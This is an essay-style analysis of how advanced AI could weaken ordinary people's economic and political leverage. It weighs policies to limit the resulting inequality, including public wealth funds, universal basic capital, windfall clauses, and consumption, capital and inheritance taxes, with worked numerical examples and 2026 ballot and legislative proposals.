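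Workers could lose much of their bargaining power with the government even if their wages don't fall. Suppose a country produces 100, workers earn 60 of it, and the government taxes all income at 40 per cent. It collects 40, of which 24 comes from wages. If half the workers go on strike, it loses 12, or 30 per cent of its revenue, and more if their machines stand idle. Now suppose AI raises output to 500 while total wages stay at 60. The government collects 200, and the same strike costs it 6 per cent of its revenue.

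### Votes, courts and customers

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, so people in a democracy would keep at least one source of power. Oil money again gives some idea of how well that power might last. Ross describes seven studies of windfalls within countries that hold elections, including Brazil, India and the United States. In all seven, the extra money helped local politicians stay in office. In Brazil, mayoral candidates also became less educated, and a 10 per cent rise in transfers from the central government went with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found. Elections continued, but voters seem to have had less control over their politicians.

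Ross's review also reports that income from sources other than taxes tends to increase social spending in autocracies but reduce taxes on elites in democracies. A majority can therefore win elections and still not get most of a windfall.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive formally but lose some of their meaning. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and explain existing ones. Courts could change in a similar way. If AI drafted and interpreted laws too complex for people to follow, citizens would have trouble using them to defend themselves. AI lawyers could make the law easier to use, but only for people who could get good ones. And a court can protect people from the government only if officials and police carry out its rulings.

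Customers have power as long as they have money. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, which is why companies pay so much attention to what ordinary people want. Kulveit and colleagues note that most people's spending money comes from wages. Without wages they would need investments or public support, so their power as customers would depend on their power as owners or voters. Drago and Laine think companies could do without ordinary customers by selling energy, computing power and robots to one another and to governments.

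### Police, soldiers and the threat of revolt

Fear of revolt has limited what elites could take even where people had no vote, and Eibl and Hertog use the same threat to explain why some oil states are generous. If oil rulers are generous mainly when they are afraid, Oman's example gives little reason to expect generosity from a government that has no revolt to fear.

Today, every government needs people to enforce its orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this limits governments. A government that mistreats the groups its soldiers and police come from risks a coup, or may have no one to defend it when others rebel. Individual officers can also refuse to shoot at a crowd. Even rich oil states must spend money to keep their armies loyal.

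Automated forces would weaken both limits, because drones, unlike soldiers, have no relatives in the crowd. AI surveillance might also let a government identify protest organisers before a protest began. Drago and Laine expect control of such forces to be more centralised, because fewer people would have to agree to an operation. They also expect it to be tighter, because software could enforce permissions that now depend on custom. They are unsure whether this would make coups easier or harder. One disloyal person with the right access could do more damage than a disloyal regiment, but there would be fewer people whom plotters could win over.

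A government would still depend on some people, such as the engineers who maintain its AI systems or the companies that supply them. These people could refuse to cooperate, but they would be few and probably well paid, so they might use their position to benefit themselves rather than the public. The order in which AI replaces jobs also matters. If it replaced clerks and programmers long before it replaced police and soldiers, people would have years to use the threat of unrest to win lasting rights. They would have much less time if security forces were automated first.

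### Why sharing might continue

Rich countries already support many people who do no paid work, including children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Drago and Laine could answer that children are future workers and pensioners are past ones, and that today's workers vote for pensions because they expect to grow old. That answer is less convincing for people whose disabilities mean they will never work. They seem to be supported more because of family ties, sympathy and votes. But workers' taxes pay for most of this support, so the example shows that workers will help others but doesn't show that the owners of AI would do the same.

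Supporting people would also become much cheaper. In the example above, paying everyone the equivalent of the old wages would take 60 per cent of output before AI and 12 per cent after it. Drago and Laine accept that greater wealth and the ideas of the Enlightenment were two reasons states began to care for their people. They think a third reason, the states' own interest in a free and educated population, has had too little attention.

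Laws and beliefs can also outlast the bargain that produced them. Norway's democracy, for example, has survived half a century of oil income. The decline of mass armies is a closer test, because governments that no longer needed millions of soldiers could have stopped rewarding them. Top tax rates fell, but the welfare state kept growing. Governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers throughout, though, so we can't tell from this history how long a welfare state would last if they didn't.

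Competition among AI owners could protect everyone else. Rival companies and politicians may want public support against one another, and an owner who fears that a competitor will capture the government has a reason to defend courts and elections. This protection works only if public support still helps rivals win. Competition between states could make matters worse. Drago and Laine expect a state that taxed AI to support its people to fall behind states that reinvested the money in AI. That danger is greatest between military rivals of similar strength. A country well ahead of its rivals, or one with an enforceable agreement to limit the race, could support its people more generously.

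### What would help decide between them

Drago and Laine also say the curse will be taking hold when rich countries' sources of government revenue look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo than the OECD average. That would be good evidence for the second step of the argument, that governments need workers less, but not for the third, because Norway is on the list. To test the third step, we have to look at what governments do once they need people less.

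| Development | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work shrink as a share of revenue in a democracy | Spending on health, schools and income support falls behind national income | That spending keeps pace |
| One occupation or region loses its work to AI before others do | Parties lose interest in its voters and its benefits shrink | Parties compete to help it |
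| A government automates much of its police or army | It makes fewer concessions to protesters than before | Concessions stay about as common |
| Countries with strong and weak institutions automate at about the same time | People lose ground in both | People lose ground only where institutions were weak |
| AI companies become a main source of revenue | They act together to cut their taxes | Some side with voters to restrain their rivals |

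## Which limits on inequality could work in an AI economy?

To limit inequality, a government can change who owns assets at the start, what those assets earn, how much it taxes, and what owners leave to their heirs. If AI reduces labour's share of income, rich countries will also have to replace the revenue they now get from taxing work, or spread ownership so that they need less revenue.

### Who owns the assets

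A public wealth fund holds shares or other assets for the state or its residents and can pay them a dividend. Universal basic capital gives each resident an equal personal claim on capital income. Korinek and Lockwood value such a scheme partly as insurance, because nobody knows how profitable AI will be. Everyone shares in the profits if they are enormous, and if they are disappointing, the claims pay little but most people still have their wages.

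*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that these claims work only if people cannot sell or accumulate them. Otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. After Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many people sold them cheaply. Hoe farmers whose fields returned to the lineage had a stronger safeguard, because no heir could build up a private estate from those fields.

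Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from a fund built up with oil revenue. In most recent years it has been between $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no change in the share of people with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They attribute this to residents spending the money locally, which created about as much work as the dividend discouraged. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer looked at how work changed with the size of the dividend and found a small fall in hours, mainly among women.

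A much larger payment might discourage work more, although that would matter less if machines did most of the work. A dividend can also shrink. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the yearly payment, and since 2016 politicians have repeatedly paid out less than the original formula would give, to help fund public services.

Companies can also promise to share future profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which a company commits to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company pledges half of its profits above 1 per cent of that, or $1.2 trillion. If it made a profit of $2 trillion in a year, it would give away $400 billion, or $50 for each of eight billion people.

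Such a promise is easy to make while no company is near the threshold, but it may be hard to enforce once a company passes it. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the excess going to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The philanthropic pledges by Anthropic's founders are not legally binding.

### What the assets earn

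Competition limits how much owners can charge, as in the earlier example where AI work sold for $4 an hour instead of $10 once nothing restricted the supply. Governments can encourage competition by blocking mergers, requiring common technical standards, or making the owners of data centres serve all customers on the same terms. Customers benefit without any tax, but competition does not help people without an income. It also removes only excess profit, so owners would still earn the ordinary return on capital, which could be most of national income if machines did most of the work.

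Where a shortage remains, the government can collect the extra profit. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Larsen and others to cap the production of robots and computing power, auction permits, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so evasion would be harder than with a tax on existing machines. However, the machines would still belong to a few owners.

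Trammell and Patel suggest narrowing the gap between the returns of large and small investors. Governments could let banks invest deposits more freely, or make it easier for fast-growing companies to list on the stock market. They could also require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American foundations must. In a fully automated economy, though, returns could be so high that the foundations' 5 per cent minimum would hardly slow a fortune's growth.

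### What is taxed

Growiec and colleagues compare the main taxes in a model with three inputs, which are physical capital (hardware, including chips and robots), human thought and AI software. Every machine needs instructions from a person or from software. Once AI can do all essential tasks, software can spread to all existing hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input. In the long run, nearly all income goes to the owners of hardware, and the shares earned from human work and AI software approach zero.

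A tax on AI software therefore loses its base. The usual proposal is a token tax, a charge on each unit of text or data that a model processes. It could reduce inequality in the short run, but Growiec and colleagues rank it last over the long run. They rank universal basic capital first, together with a basic income funded by taxing capital. The ranking depends on software becoming abundant. If one company kept a model that nobody could match, its software could continue to earn a large share of income, and a token tax would still raise money.

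A basic income also has to grow with the economy. If it started at 14 per cent of output per person and stayed fixed while output per person grew by 7 per cent a year, it would be worth less than 4 per cent of output per person after twenty years. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for slow growth in payments. Basic capital avoids this problem because the income from it rises with the capital.

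Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it does not reduce how much of it exists. But natural resources account for no more than about 5 per cent of income worldwide. In an economy that produces $100,000 per person, taxing away all of that income would raise at most about $5,000 per person. Trammell and Patel expect the share to rise eventually, but perhaps only after robot factories and solar panels have covered much of the planet.

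Taxes on consumption would keep raising revenue for longer than taxes on wages. In *The future of tax policy*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) say they think consumption taxes could become a main source of revenue once AI displaces human labour. A constant consumption tax takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later, so it does not discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use to produce other things. On this principle, a government would tax a household's AI entertainment but not the AI that designs a factory, because taxing the design AI would slow later production.

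Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally, is the most efficient choice in an economy driven by capital, but they object that it doesn't limit ownership. A billionaire who spends little and reinvests the rest would pay little tax while controlling more of the economy each year.

Consumption taxes would also fail if AI systems used a growing share of output for their own expansion, because people would consume a shrinking share. For that stage, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI systems themselves and compare the problem to harvesting. Suppose a stock of 100 grows by 10 per cent a year. People could take 10 every year and keep the stock constant. If they took only 4 per cent a year, the stock would grow by 6 per cent a year, and after 16 years their yearly harvest would exceed 10. The best rate depends on how much people care about the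 later years and on whether they can still collect the tax.

Changes on this scale have happened before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible shift to the arrival of the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax. Each of these followed a major economic change, sometimes belatedly.

### What is inherited

Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, possibly with a payment to every newborn. They expect this to do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital, because people care less about their heirs' spending than about their own. About half of what people leave is money they did not live long enough to spend.

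In the inheritance model that Bowles and Fochesato use, a flat tax would not by itself make wealth more equal, because it cuts every inheritance by the same proportion. A progressive tax lowers β, which measures how strongly wealth passes from parents to children. For example, β is multiplied by 0.8 if the rules let a fortune 10 times the typical size pass on 6.3 times the typical amount, let one 100 times the typical size pass on 40 times that amount, and top up small inheritances by the same formula. If β was 0.9, it falls to 0.72, and the long-run Gini falls from 0.58 to 0.39, with the same shocks as before.

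An inheritance tax applies only when wealth changes hands, so trusts could weaken it, much as entails protected estates in Tuscany. If AI greatly extended life, or if foundations held most large fortunes, governments would rarely have an inheritance to tax.

### A wealth tax and a public fund compared

A hypothetical economy produces $100,000 per person a year after replacing worn-out machines. Of this, $70,000 goes to owners of capital and $30,000 to workers. The government could either tax all wealth at 2 per cent a year or own 20 per cent of all capital through a public fund. This example assumes that nobody evades the tax, the fund earns the average return, and neither policy changes how much people save or produce.

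If capital earns 10 per cent a year, the total stock is worth $700,000 per person. The 2 per cent tax on that stock raises $14,000 per person. The fund receives 20 per cent of the $70,000 annual return, which is also $14,000. At other rates of return, the two policies raise different amounts.

| Return on capital | Capital per person | Revenue from a 2% wealth tax, per person | Income of a fund with 20% of capital, per person |
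|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,400,000 | $28,000 | $14,000 |
| 10% | $700,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| 20% | $350,000 | $7,000 | $14,000 |
| 100% | $70,000 | $1,400 | $14,000 |

The fund always receives a fifth of capital income. A wealth tax at a fixed rate takes a smaller share of that income as returns rise, so it would be weakest in the explosive economy that Trammell and Patel consider possible. A tax on capital income, or a wealth tax whose rate rose with returns, would avoid this problem.

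To keep its 20 per cent stake, the fund must reinvest the same share of its income as private owners do. If they reinvest 40 per cent, the fund has $8,400 per person left for dividends. The government also has to acquire the stake. At a return of 10 per cent, buying it would cost $140,000 per person, more than a year's output, so the government would have to receive shares as a gift, take them as a tax, or buy them slowly.

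The wealth tax would also raise less in practice. If it applied only to large fortunes holding 60 per cent of all wealth, and a quarter of that wealth went untaxed, revenue at a 10 per cent return would fall from $14,000 to $6,300.

Sharing the full $14,000 equally would still leave considerable inequality. If wealth has the American Gini of 0.75, pay has a Gini of 0.40, and the same people are at the top of both, the income Gini would fall from about 0.65 to 0.54.

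The two policies also affect later generations differently. If the largest fortunes grow two percentage points a year faster than others, an annual 2 per cent tax on only those fortunes would cancel the advantage, but a flat tax on everyone would not. The public fund guarantees residents their fifth, but a few families could still end up with the other four-fifths.

### Who would really pay a capital tax?

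Trammell and Patel think a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. Albrecht replies that workers could end up paying it. In his model, savers require a certain return after tax and spend their money instead if they can't get it. A tax therefore reduces investment until capital is so scarce that its pre-tax return rises enough to cover the tax. Owners who keep saving get the same after-tax return as before, while workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less.

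The size of the wage loss depends on how income is divided between capital and labour. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, a 1 per cent rise in the required return on capital lowers wages by a percentage about equal to the capital share divided by the labour share. The loss is about 0.67 per cent when owners of capital receive 40 per cent of income, and 2.33 per cent when they receive 70 per cent. Albrecht stresses that easy substitution between capital and labour makes the loss larger, because firms then cut back more on capital when it becomes expensive.

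In the economy above, a 1 per cent tax on capital income would raise about $700 per person. A wage of $30,000 would eventually fall by 2.33 per cent, which is also about $700. If the government shared the revenue equally, a worker on the average wage would gain almost nothing. A person without a job would gain $700, but the money would come from well-paid workers rather than the owners of capital.

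Worldwide coordination would stop owners from moving their capital to another country, but it would not solve this problem, because they could still choose not to accumulate capital. Albrecht is mainly concerned with the decades in which labour still earns a substantial share of income. As that share approaches zero, workers have few wages left to lose, and the tax's main drawback becomes slower growth.

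Trammell and Patel accept that cost and expect it to be greater than it is today, because saving would drive growth once machines could build more machines. If a tax cut growth from 7 to 6 per cent a year, output after twenty years would be 17 per cent lower, but still more than three times its starting level. Someone who owned no capital could still be far better off with a share of that smaller output.

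Much depends on how strongly savers respond to a tax. People who accumulate wealth for power or admiration might save almost as much after tax, and would then bear most of the tax themselves. A levy on profits above the return that investors need would also preserve their incentive to invest, as would a one-time levy on existing wealth if they believed it would never be repeated. Growiec and colleagues cannot settle the dispute because they deliberately leave saving decisions out of most of their model.

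### Moving wealth and valuing it

Owners can move capital without shipping any machines, by investing new money elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all the income into the other country, after about a decade that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised its tax. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, this takes a year at most.

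Tax havens now have small economies because they have few workers. With full automation, a haven could fill up with robot factories and become too powerful for other countries to punish. Taxes on consumption and land are less vulnerable, since a government can collect them wherever the factories are. Countries without leading AI companies face another problem, because much of the income from AI belongs to foreigners. Growiec and colleagues cite a proposal to base each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country.

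Private companies are hard to tax because nobody knows what they are worth until someone buys the shares. A 1 per cent stake in Anthropic was worth about $0.6 billion at its March 2025 valuation and $11 billion after its listing in November 2026. A 2 per cent wealth tax on that stake would have risen from $12 million to $220 million. Governments could accept payment in shares instead, because they can calculate 2 per cent of a holding without knowing its price.

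European wealth taxes have had trouble with both problems. Twelve OECD countries taxed individuals' net wealth in 1990, and only four did in 2017. Many of these taxes exempted business assets, which make up much of the largest fortunes, and most raised well under 1 per cent of national output. In Switzerland, where cantons set their own rates, Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43 per cent within six years. People moving between cantons accounted for about a quarter of the increase and higher house prices for a fifth. Much of the rest was probably wealth that people had hidden, as Swiss banks did not report their customers' holdings to the tax authorities.

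Moving to another country is harder than moving to the next canton. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues found that raising the top rate of Scandinavian wealth taxes by one percentage point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 per cent in the long run. Europe's experience suggests that exemptions and hidden assets were bigger problems than emigration. But these economies still needed workers, so we can infer little from this evidence about where owners would put robot factories.

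### Votes on taxing large fortunes

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, the largest test yet of public support for an American wealth tax. It would have imposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). The union behind the measure had expected it to raise $100 billion, roughly $2,500 per resident. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, and the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed it.

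Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) explains that only another popular vote can undo it. The union has said it will try again in 2028.

In the same election, voters in three states supported taxes on high incomes. Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted higher rates for people with higher incomes. Voters may object more to taxing assets than to taxing income. But the campaigns in Washington and Colorado spent far less, so the spending in California could also explain the difference.

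Taxes on large fortunes have also been voted down in Europe. France's National Assembly rejected a 2 per cent minimum tax on fortunes above €100 million in October 2025. A month later, 78 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 per cent tax on inheritances above 50 million francs.

A federal wealth tax in the United States would also face a legal challenge. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, so a wealth tax would be almost unworkable if courts treated it as direct. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Congress may tax gains that owners have not yet received.

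### Proposals for public shares in AI companies

Public ownership has attracted a broader range of supporters. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares, but Anthropic was not taking part. The plan had no legal mechanism at that point (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

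Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have a far larger stake. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* announced a bill on 18 June to create a fund that would give the public half of the largest AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time tax in shares, and an independent commission would oversee the fund, Newsday reports. The tax would apply to companies with $200 million in yearly AI sales. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* adds that companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations.

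Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* mentions dividends of $1,000. For about 340 million Americans, that would cost $340 billion a year, just under 5 per cent of a $7 trillion fund. Two weeks later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's idea that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their shares to a public fund. If that fund covered the same companies and paid out at the same rate, each American would get about $100 a year.

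A government that owns part of an AI company also profits when the company charges more or avoids a costly safety rule. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a government stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. Cameron (2026), in the newsletter essay *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are too unlike the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds. Norway's fund, for instance, invests oil money abroad in thousands of companies, so it does not depend on the oil industry. An American fund could reduce both this conflict of interest and its dependence on AI by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of assets, but residents would then gain less if AI companies came to dominate the economy.

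### Historical limits and modern counterparts

Some of the forces that once kept inequality down have a plausible modern substitute, while others depended on conditions that AI could remove.

| Historical limit | Modern counterpart | Condition it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing food and good luck among neighbours | Basic income | Revenue that grows with capital income |
| Communal grain stores | Public wealth fund with equal dividends | Rules that stop politicians from spending the fund or cutting the dividend |
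| Lineage land that no heir could keep | Universal basic capital | Claims that people cannot sell |
| Equal division of estates among heirs | Progressive inheritance tax | Limits on trusts and on foundations that never spend their wealth |
| Open land that anyone could farm | Open AI models and fair access to computing power | No other scarce input, such as power or permits, in a few hands |
| High wages after the Black Death | Higher pay for work that people want humans to do | Demand for human work that machines cannot satisfy |
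| Wartime taxes on the rich | Progressive tax on capital | Cooperation between countries, and a case for the tax that persuades voters in peacetime |
| Seizure and redistribution of property | One-time tax paid in company shares | Investors' belief that it will not happen again |
| Inflation that wiped out bonds | No close counterpart | Large fortunes held as fixed payments, whereas AI wealth consists mostly of shares |
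| Homes and pensions bought from rising wages | Pension funds and public savings accounts that own AI shares | Wages to save from, or free shares for people without them |
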